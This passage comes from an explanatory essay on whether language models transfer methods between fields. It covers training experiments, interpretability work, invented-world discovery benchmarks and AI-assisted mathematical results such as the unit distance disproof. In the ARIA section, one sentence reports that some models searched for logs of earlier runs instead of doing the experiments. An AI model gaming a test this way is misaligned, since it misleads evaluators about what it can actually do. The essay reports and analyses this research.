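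Qwen3-4B was first trained to imitate 1,000 worked counterexamples and then trained by reinforcement learning on about 3,500 more claims. On 201 new claims, its success rate rose from 30% to 35% after imitation and to 50% after reinforcement learning. It improved in all six branches of mathematics tested. In real analysis, the theory behind calculus, it rose from 23% to 46%, though only 6.7% of the reinforcement learning problems came from that branch. Zouak and colleagues take this as a sign of a transferable skill. But the test had only 13 claims from real analysis, so the model went from three correct answers to six. The training also covered every branch in the test, so showing transfer between branches would require leaving one out of the training entirely.

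They also gave the models standard mathematics tests that did not ask for counterexamples. The table gives averages over four training runs, with two versions of the reward.

| Test | Before | After imitation | Then partial-credit reward | Or all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| College mathematics | 34% | 54% | 70% | 72% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
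| Recognising true theorems | 27% | 0% | 33% | 66% |

Imitation alone accounts for 42 of the 52 points gained on MATH-500, where the score rose from 13% to 65%. Zouak and colleagues explain that the original model scored low largely because it did not format its answers as the scoring program required. GSM8K is more informative because the model already formatted those answers correctly. On that test, imitation did not raise the score, and reinforcement learning added about 5 points.

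Even those 5 points may have nothing to do with counterexamples. The original model often ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, and reinforcement learning could have taught it to finish in time. Researchers could test this by giving another copy the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary algebra. If both copies gained 5 points on GSM8K, the gain could not be attributed to the counterexamples.

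The last row of the table shows what happens when a model learns a technique without learning when to use it. The model was trained to imitate examples that all involved false claims, and afterwards it tried to disprove everything, including true theorems. When asked explicitly whether a claim was true or false, it called 70% of true theorems false. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward fixed this, even though the training still contained no true theorems. Under that reward, giving up scored no worse than a wrong counterexample, so the model learned to hold back when it was unsure, whereas partial credit always made it worth trying something. In *Manufactoria*, partial credit allowed the model to start learning, so a good compromise may be to begin with it and then remove it, as that experiment did.

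### Reading the method from the answer

A model's method is easiest to identify when its answer shows the steps. A *Manufactoria* program has to contain the steps for matching a pattern, and a Countdown answer shows which numbers the player combined first.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses this property of Countdown by drawing each answer as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The expression (a + b) × (c − d) gives a balanced tree, with two small calculations that are combined at the end, while a − (b × (c + d)) gives a lopsided one, in which each calculation depends on another inside it. During reinforcement learning, models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. They also solved problems with more numbers than they had practised and produced tree shapes that were new to them, which suggests that they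 were reusing the smaller calculations. They still had trouble when the nested part was on the right, a weakness that an overall score would hide.

For most questions, the answer is only a number or a sentence, and the steps a model writes out may not be the ones it used. Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the written answers to their string problems by type of error. This shows how the written steps changed, but not what produced them.

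### Tracing an answer to training documents

Another approach is to look for the documents that taught the model its method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. In principle, one could delete a document, train the model again and see how the answer changed. That is far too expensive for millions of documents, so they used an estimate called an influence function:

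influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and L is the model's prediction error on the document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L describe how each responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely.

They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones for each model. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, linear equations, or the slope of a line through two points:

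slope = (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁)

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to the mathematical questions, but they often explained or demonstrated the procedure in formulas or computer code. In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document that influenced the answer to one question also tended to influence the answers to others of the same type. Documents rarely influenced the answers to several factual questions. The models therefore seem to have learned a general procedure for slopes from many examples, without having to store each answer.

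This is good evidence that models learn techniques from text, but every comparison was within a single task. It would suggest transfer if documents about heat ranked near the top for a question about options, and documents about equally difficult but unrelated physics ranked much lower. Even then, the influence might come from shared notation. The estimates also rest on several simplifications, such as ignoring the attention layers, and on a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from a much larger training set. Ranking the documents for a single question takes nearly as much computation as pretraining if nothing is shared between questions, which is why the study used only about 80 questions per model. Deleting the documents from a small model's training set and retraining it, as Dai's group did for grammar, gives a more direct answer.

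### Finding the same component in two places

Researchers can also look inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by building a substitute network that imitates it with more interpretable parts, called features. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the answer's approximate size while others computed its last digit. One of the last-digit features was active when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9, and it indicated that the answer ended in 5.

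The same feature was active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again requires adding 9 and 6. Finding the same feature active in both arithmetic and dating a journal is more direct evidence of a technique used in two domains than any test score can be. The model's own account is not enough, because when it was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

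However, adding two digits is a very small technique that many methods use, so finding this feature at work in both physics and finance would not show that a model had solved both problems in the same way. Solving the heat equation takes many steps, and researchers would have to find most of them, in the same arrangement, in both domains. The substitute network can also differ from the original, and this kind of analysis gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A stronger test is to switch off the shared components and see whether the model gets worse in both domains but not on a control task.

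### Inferring an algorithm from what a network learns fastest

Networks can give identical answers and still differ in how quickly they learn something new. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, use this difference to work out which algorithm a network has learned. They trained 100 very small networks to turn any number x into 2x + 2. A network could do this by doubling and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling:

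2 · x + 2

2 · (x + 1)

The two algorithms give the same answer for every x. But a network that doubles first needs only one change to compute 4x + 2, multiplying by 4 instead of 2. A network that adds first needs only one change to compute 4(x + 1), which is 4x + 4. So the researchers trained each network on both new rules and recorded which it learned faster. They repeated this with five more pairs of similar rules, and assigned a network to an algorithm if at least five of the six pairs gave the same result.

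The method classified 54 networks as adding first and 13 as doubling first, and left 33 unclassified. If the six pairs were independent coin tosses, about 22 of the 100 networks would have been classified by chance, compared with the 67 that were. But the pairs are so alike (8x + 2 against 8x + 8, then 10x + 2 against 10x + 10) that they can hardly count as independent, so chance could have classified more than 22. The networks' accuracy did not indicate which group they belonged to, and their internal signals and connection strengths gave only weak clues.

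This leaves nothing to check the classification against. Morrison and colleagues describe a hand-built network whose learning speed indicates one algorithm and whose internal parts indicate another. They consider defining a network's algorithm by its learning speed, in which case learning speed could not give the wrong answer. Researchers studying transfer would be safer treating learning speed as one kind of evidence among several.

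The two-copy experiment with *Manufactoria* already works in much the same way, since the difference in what the copies could learn next suggests that one of them reused a method for matching patterns. A researcher could do the same with a language model that has learned to solve the heat equation, by comparing how many examples it needs to learn a financial problem that the method fits with how many it needs for an equally hard one that the method doesn't fit. A large difference would show that knowing the heat equation helps the model learn the financial problem, but not that the model would think of using the equation without those examples.

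## Current models investigating invented worlds

Most of the experiments so far used small models because researchers could afford to retrain them. Few people can retrain the strongest language models, but anyone with access can give one an invented world to investigate. If the experimenter made up the world's laws, no training text states them, so the model has to find them by experiment. The experimenter can also build two worlds that share one mechanism and test whether investigating the first helps the model investigate the second.

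### Laws that no training text contains

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one, the attraction between two particles turns into repulsion and back again at regular intervals, so a model that runs only short experiments will get the law wrong. Others contain particles that exert a force but never appear in the data. The model chooses where to put test particles, receives noisy records of their motion, then submits a formula and a written explanation. It passes if the formula predicts new trajectories accurately and a separate language model scores the explanation at least 9 out of 10 using an expert's marking guide. Of the eleven models tested, the strongest passed in about half the worlds. The models usually failed in worlds where something was hidden.

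Physicists have already written about some ingredients of these laws, such as unseen matter and forces that fade exponentially, so a model may know them. But it cannot have read which ones operate in a particular invented world, so its answer still counts as a discovery.

ARIA, a British research funding agency, ran a similar test on more subjects. Its *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) introduces Albert, a system by Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha in which language models take turns proposing hypotheses, choosing an experiment and running it on simulated instruments. ARIA's fuller account, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), reports that Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five worlds, each with about five rules unlike anything on Earth. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causes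 and effects. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found two of the chemistry rules and all the causal ones. Neither model found more than three rules in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds.

These scores are generous because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting a long list of guesses. But the scoring method does not explain why scores rose sharply over the six months before June 2026. ARIA had tested only Gemini and GPT models and planned to add others. Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

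Even in an invented world, a model may be able to get answers from records of earlier runs. In early runs, some of ARIA's models looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA had to isolate each run from the others.

### Finding the form of a law

Physicists call a trial form for an unknown law an ansatz. Most tests of automated discovery supply part of it, for example by listing the relevant variables. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on 80 generated worlds where they had to work out the form themselves. The worlds come from 20 domains, including ecology, chemical reactions and networks.

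In an ecology world, the model might be able to measure a population, x, but not its food supply, z. It can set the rate u at which food arrives. A simple hypothesis would be

dx/dt = −a·x + b·S(z)

dz/dt = u − c·z − x·z

where S is a response that levels off when food is plentiful. The model has to decide that z exists, that x depends on it, and that the dependence levels off. It writes its hypothesis as a short program, and a fitting routine supplied with the test estimates constants such as a, b and c.

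Each experiment uses up part of a limited budget. In the ecology worlds, an ordinary run uses one or two units, holding a population fixed uses 6 to 9, and reading a hidden quantity once uses 15 to 40. One such world has a budget of 243 units. To set the budgets, Ji and colleagues looked for the set of experiments that could be used to fit the true program with the fewest units, then allowed 2.5 to 4 times as many. A model can therefore make some mistakes, but it cannot run every experiment.

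The final program has to predict experiments that the model never saw. Some start outside the range the model could explore, some involve new interventions, and some run up to ten times longer than usual. In worlds without randomness, the program passes if its average error in every group of tests is below a tenth of the system's own variation. A different formula that makes the same predictions also passes.

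GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other model solved more than 24. In 268 of the 490 failed investigations, the model had enough data from its experiments for the true program to pass with constants estimated by the fitting routine. In these cases the model lacked the right equations, which knowledge from another world might supply.

### Taking a program to a second world

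Some mechanisms recur in nature. For example, the same levelling-off law describes how enzymes work, how microbes take up nutrients and how predators feed. For their transfer test, Ji and colleagues built four sets of three worlds. In each set, the first world and a related world share a generated mechanism, but it acts on different variables within different equations. The third world, a control, is the same as the related world except that another mechanism replaces the shared one.

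A model investigates the first world and submits a program. A fresh copy of the model then receives that program as a starting hypothesis for the related world, while another copy starts without one. Both kinds of copy also investigate the control world. Nine models and four sets make 36 studies, but one model submitted no program for its first world, which leaves 35.

| Model | Main worlds solved (of 80) | First worlds solved | Related worlds: no program | Related worlds: own program | Control worlds: no program | Control worlds: own program |
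|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
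| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 230 of 720 | 6 of 35 | 4 of 35 | 6 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

With its own program, a model solved more related worlds (six instead of four) and fewer control worlds (none instead of one). The transfer effect is (17.1 − 11.4) − (0 − 2.9), or about 8.6 percentage points. This amounts to only three worlds, one of which comes from the drop in control worlds solved.

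Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Claude gained two related worlds and Muse gained one, while Kimi lost one. Four tosses of a fair coin split three to one or more unevenly in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes. Results also varied between runs. About a fifth of them changed when GPT and Claude investigated some of the main worlds again with new measurement noise.

Another weakness of the test was that most of the programs were wrong. A model that failed to find the mechanism in the first world has nothing correct to carry over. Ji and colleagues therefore added a third starting point, in which a fresh copy of the model receives the true program of the first world.

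| Starting point | Related worlds solved | Control worlds solved | Related worlds, where the model had solved the first world | Related worlds, where it had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 29 |
| Its own program | 6 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 29 |
| The true program | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 30 |

Copies that had a correct program, whether their own or the true one, solved 15 of 42 related worlds, compared with 5 of 64 for copies without one. Ji and colleagues compared copies only within the same study, so that differences between models or problems could not produce the gap. They found that chance would produce such a gap about twice in a thousand times. This is much better evidence than the original comparison, although only nine of the studies had the mix of outcomes required for the calculation.

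It is less clear that the shared mechanism was responsible. A correct program also shows a model what a good answer looks like, which could help in any world. The control worlds should reveal such a general benefit, but they were so hard that models rarely solved them. The true program multiplied the success rate by 2.4 on related worlds and by 1.9 on control worlds. If a good example roughly doubles a model's chances everywhere, the absolute gain will look large on the easier worlds and tiny on the harder ones. Using control worlds that models solve as often as the related ones would settle this, as would running several times as many studies.

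### Methods passed on in writing

Even a clear result from this test would not show that a model can carry a method in its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. The fresh copy's prompt contained the program and an instruction to start from it, so the copy did not have to remember the first world or think of it at the right moment. The instruction resembles the hint that helped Gick and Holyoak's students. An overseer can also read or delete a written program, but not a method spread over billions of these numbers.

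A program for one world is also closer to a hypothesis than to a technique, because it describes how something works but not how to find that out. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing techniques. In its system, one language model attempts simulated physics puzzles, and another reads the records and writes short pieces of advice for later attempts. The worlds obey ordinary physics, but the puzzles are hard to solve without experimenting. In one, the player drops a ball on a catapult to throw a second ball onto a target. One piece of advice from this puzzle is that when a slight change in the drop moves the landing point a long way, the player should try halfway between the last two positions instead of continuing to adjust in small steps. This procedure, called bisection, works in many other domains.

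Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of the catapult puzzles by experimenting without advice, and 44% with advice drawn from three easier kinds of puzzle. The advice was not based on any attempts at the catapult, but its writer had read a description of the catapult puzzle and chose and reworded the lessons to suit it. Part of the gain may therefore come from the writer's planning for the catapult, which could have been done without lessons from other puzzles.

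Adapting the advice to the new puzzle seems to matter. On another kind of puzzle, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 12% without advice and 50% with advice from the same kind of puzzle. It solved 9% when Chandra and colleagues gave it advice from a different kind without rewriting that advice. Stronger models leave less room for advice to help, at least on the catapult puzzles, where GPT-6 Astra solved 92% by experimenting without advice.

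Written methods helped much less in ARIA. Albert had to mix 40 imaginary compounds into the best possible material and was charged for every experiment. In some runs, Albert could read notes on strategy from earlier runs, but not the recipes themselves. Over 50 runs for each of four models, neither the notes nor the freedom to write code automatically helped much. Language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about how to search for the best mixture, so general notes on strategy may have added little.

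### Seeing what fits before it works

In all these tests, researchers gave the model the earlier knowledge. Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, but they also recorded when the knowledge began to help and had human results for comparison.

Their game is a simulated room with seven levers and a door. In each attempt, the player pushes two levers in order and then tries the door. Three of the possible pairs open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find all three. In some rooms, one lever unlocks three others, while in the rest, any of three levers unlocks the same fourth one. The levers' positions and colours change from room to room.

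About 60 separate copies of each model played without help, and another 60 played with a list of the three solutions from an earlier room of the same type. The human figures come from a 2018 experiment by Edmonds and colleagues, whose participants had played earlier rooms themselves.

| Player | Average attempts, no earlier room | Average attempts, after an earlier room | Statistically reliable? |
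|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | Yes |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | No |

People found their first solution sooner after an earlier room, in 4.99 attempts instead of 8.97. None of the models was reliably faster to its first solution. Gemini found its second solution sooner, in 1.13 attempts instead of 3.30, and DeepSeek also found its second solution sooner. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply an abstract pattern from the start, whereas models can use it only after a first success shows how it fits the new room. If so, these models are poor at recognising in advance that a method will fit, and in a new domain they would get little help from past experience until something had worked there.

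However, the game itself produces part of this pattern. Seven levers make 42 ordered pairs, of which three open the door, so a first attempt succeeds 1 time in 14. Knowing the type of room doesn't improve those odds, because the type doesn't reveal which levers matter. After one success, knowing the type helps a lot, because the player knows whether to keep the first lever and change the second, or the reverse. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore see much of the benefit at the second solution. People may have started faster in large part because they had practised the game, whereas the models had only read a list.

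Gemini also had little to gain, because with no earlier room it found its first solution in 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people needed after practice. Claude needed about seven and had more to gain, so its failure to speed up is better evidence for the researchers' view. The study also didn't test models on a room after they had read solutions from the other type, so Gemini's improvement might come simply from seeing what a solution looks like. All four models are about a year old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with stronger ones.

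### Noticing that there is something to find

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested whether newer models could recognize a changed physical law without being told that anything was unusual. They put twelve models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and invited them to explore. In 14 versions of the room, one law differed from ordinary physics. To score, a model had to state that law correctly and support it with experiments.

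GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of its 42 runs, and the other eleven models succeeded in none of theirs. In one room, a force drove a red ball north, and pushing any object briefly switched the force off. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball start moving again by itself, postponed its planned test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan.

The zeros partly reflect the demand for evidence. Claude Opus 5 also stated the right law in 7 runs, but none of its reports had enough experimental support. (The judge was another OpenAI model, which might have favoured GPT's style of report.)

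Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room. Its successes rose from 7 to 12. Failing to notice that a law had been altered therefore explains some of its failures, but it still missed the law in 29 of the 42 runs when it knew there was one to find. Because the model received the instruction and the clue together, it is unclear which of them helped. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would recall a method from an earlier room when it was in a later one.

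### Real discoveries in disguise

Invented worlds guarantee that the answer is new, but their problems are simpler than those of real research. The AInstein puzzles are instead made from real discoveries with the solutions hidden. For the full study, Mishra and colleagues used 1,214 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. One language model rewrote each paper's summary as a problem without revealing the solution, and another proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism.

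They tested three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, produced a workable proposal for more than 70% of the problems, but matched the published solution at most 19% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B itself judged which proposals were workable, though a second model ranked the three in the same order. Twenty researchers also compared proposals with published solutions to newer problems. When they thought one solved the problem better, they chose the model's proposal 73.5% of the time. Nobody had built any of the proposals, so a plausible one could still fail in practice.

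Mishra and colleagues argue that the models do well with familiar methods and fail when the solution has to come from another field. Their main example is speeding up AI agents that work one step at a time. The published solution uses a technique from computer processors, which predict the next instruction, start on it early, and discard the work if the prediction was wrong. Two of the models suggested ordinary improvements instead, such as storing results for reuse.

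This would be an important limit, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists mainly of a few worked examples and a grouping of the proposals by similarity, rather than a comparison of problems whose solutions came from another field with the rest. A model that missed the published analogy may also have found a different solution that works. All three models date from 2025 and are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Sorting the 1,214 problems by whether their solutions came from another field, and running the current models on both groups, would show whether the limit was real and whether it still holds.

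## Mathematical discoveries that used methods from another field

The AInstein puzzles did not settle whether current models can take a solution from another field. Mathematics offers more direct evidence, because AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, and mathematicians can read a proof to see where its methods came from. These solutions are real, but there is no control for comparison, and researchers chose which ones to report.

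### Points at distance one

One problem in geometry is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős found that a grid gives many more pairs if it is shrunk so that some longer distance between its points equals one unit.

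On a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart when the squares of the horizontal and vertical gaps between them add up to 65. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point far from the edge has 16 others at that distance, which makes about 8n pairs in all. The number 65 is 5 × 13. Multiplying by another suitable prime, 17, doubles the count to about 16n, but the distance is now √1105, so the grid must be larger before the points near its edges stop mattering. With the best choice for each n, the number of pairs is at least

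n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement of points, which would mean that no arrangement could keep up with n^1.01, or any other fixed power above 1, for ever. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit anyone has proved, which dates from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

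OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. It produced the mathematics in a single run, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help improve the write-up.

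### How the disproof works

Erdős's grid already has some number theory in it. Its points can stand for the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two factors among these numbers:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor from each line gives a number of size √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of choices. The same factors also give numbers of size 1, such as (3 + 2i)/(3 − 2i) = (5 + 12i)/13. Adding such a number to a point moves it one unit, so a construction with many of these "unit steps" has many pairs at distance one.

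Erdős obtained more choices by using more primes, whereas the model kept a fixed set of primes and worked in number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding the roots of chosen equations. In a large enough field, one prime can split into f pairs of factors, with f as large as one likes. If each pair offers two choices, there are 2^f combinations.

However, larger fields cause two losses. In most of them, some combinations of factors do not correspond to an actual number, so not every combination gives a unit step. The numbers also tend to spread out more thinly, which leaves fewer points to connect. The construction works only if both losses, measured per unit of f, stay below a fixed limit as f grows.

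Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build such fields. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich proved that infinite class field towers exist. These are endless sequences of number fields, each containing the one before, in which those quantities stay within such a limit. One can also choose a tower in which a particular prime splits completely at every level. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, uses the prime 101 in its version of the proof.

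The last step is to turn these numbers into points on a plane. A number in one of these fields has f complex values, because the roots that define the field are interchangeable, just as −√2 satisfies the same equation as √2. These values are the coordinates of a single point in a space with f complex dimensions. The model's construction uses fields in which a number that has size 1 in one of these dimensions has size 1 in all of them. A unit step is therefore short in every dimension, so from most points in a large region it leads to another point in the region.

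Now take all the suitable points in the region and keep only the first of each point's f values. This flattens the whole arrangement onto a plane without putting any two points in the same place, and every unit step still has length one. The plane then holds at most B^f points and, ignoring a factor of two, at least A^f pairs at distance one. A and B do not depend on f, and with enough unit steps A is larger than B. This means that

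number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log A / log B)

For example, if A were 110 and B were 100, the exponent would stay at about 1.02 as the arrangement grew. Any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

The true exponent is much closer to 1. The model's proof shows that some δ exists but does not give its value. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician in that group, later refined the argument and raised δ to 0.014. Even with this value, the extra factor n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹.

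### How much of it was new

Most of the proof's components had already been published. Alon and colleagues trace the method for finding the numbers used as unit steps to a 2007 paper by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who needed only one such number, while the new proof needs a great many. A 2021 paper by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna contains towers of number fields with stronger properties than the proof requires. Other mathematicians had used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high-dimensional spaces. The new step was to let the size of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

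These precedents show that the technique moved between fields that were already partly connected. Erdős's own construction had linked the problem to number theory 80 years earlier, and the work on sphere packing had linked class field towers to geometry. A model trained on both could combine the two links. But codes and sphere packings naturally involve many dimensions, so a high-dimensional lattice is an obvious tool for studying them. It is a much less obvious tool for a problem about points in a plane.

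Sawin explains why a mathematician who tried this approach would probably have given up. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and take more and more points from it. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests that a sequence of ever larger fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, had looked for a counterexample using varying fields of limited size and made no progress. He had also thought of using growing fields, but he calls the idea "very scary" because the calculations are hard to keep track of and often produce nothing useful.

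Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks a human would have needed to meet four unlikely conditions at once to find the disproof. They would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that the towers existed. He was less surprised once he learned that the proof was a counterexample that generalised the original grid. Arul Shankar was more impressed, and thinks the result shows that models can have original and ingenious ideas. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan takes a position between these two, regarding the disproof as a conceptual advance that still combined existing ideas.

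The three views are compatible if combining ideas can itself be original. The combination matters most for transfer, because a technique taken from another field is by definition an existing idea. The disproof did not require a new premise of the kind that Zahavy thinks language models cannot form.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one a month earlier, for as long as they later spent studying the model's proof. Nobody can test this now that the experts know the answer. The experts in her scenario would also start with a large part of the solution, because they would know to look for a counterexample and which specialists to invite. By her own account, nobody had any particular reason to look for one or to invite those specialists.

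The technique may not extend much further. Sawin tried to extend the construction to two related problems and met serious obstacles in both. One is to find the smallest possible number of different distances among n points. In the unit distance problem, each factor of a prime like 101 can at least double the number of useful combinations. In the different distances problem, the corresponding gain is only about 1%, too little to offset the disadvantages of a larger field.

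### The model's recorded reasoning

A finished proof shows which methods it uses but not how anyone came to try them, as the history of the option formula illustrates. For the unit distance problem, there is some further evidence because OpenAI published an abridged version of the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

According to Shankar, the model spent most of this record trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked out the details of the crucial one methodically. At one point it wrote that a counterexample might require algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be an opportunity instead of a nuisance, concluding, "Number fields deserve a closer look." If the record accurately reflects how the model worked, it noticed without a hint that a method from another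 field might fit, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do.

The record is not a complete guide, because models do not always write down the steps they use. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also contributed to the remarks, notes that a lot more thought could lie behind each written step. The model's failure to cite closely related work also does not show that it found those ideas independently. Wood points out that people would assume this of a human author, but the model is in some sense familiar with all the earlier literature. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, lists crediting ideas among the norms of mathematics that the result has strained.

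Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard the discovery was. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints from which they could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits, a solver without them could try every possible series, so he takes the difficulty to be roughly

2^k + t

where t is the time the expert needs once they have the hints. His first two hints for the unit distance problem are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. The third, which Sawin suggested, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small.

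Gowers counts the first hint, to look for a counterexample, as more than one bit of information, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof, because experts thought a counterexample so unlikely. By the earlier calculation, the hint provides −log2(0.05), or about 4.3 bits, to someone who gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false. It provides fewer bits to a model that assigns a higher probability to the conjecture being false.

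The formula also shows that a solver can make up for missing insight by trying more routes. A solver who lacks 10 bits of hints has about a thousand routes to try, which is too many for most mathematicians but not for a machine. A solver who lacks 40 bits has about a trillion. Gowers guesses, while warning that he is speculating, that the disproof needed a fairly short series of hints, and that Guth and Katz's solution of the distinct distances problem, which brought several surprising ideas into the subject, would have needed a much longer one. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof of the conjecture, since a proof would probably have required a major new idea. But he also predicted that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

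### The Riemann hypothesis

Six months later, an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by no more than roughly the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is within about a million of that count.

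Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which concerns primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

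The borrowed method comes from function fields, a setting in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved the corresponding hypothesis there long ago, and in the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to do it. To count the solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but m times over, as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions N must satisfy

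N ≤ d/m

If a nonzero polynomial has degree d = 1,000 and each solution is a root repeated at least m = 10 times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Without the repeats, the bound would be 1,000. Mathematicians check for repeated roots by differentiating the polynomial. There is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number like 7, which is one reason the method had not carried over to whole numbers.

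Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they got around this. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a comparable situation among the whole numbers. Ideas from the simplified setting then led the pair to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. They built a chain of theta lifts, each imitating one of Stepanov's repeats. Claude suggested a chain of about √X links for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such contributions, and writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

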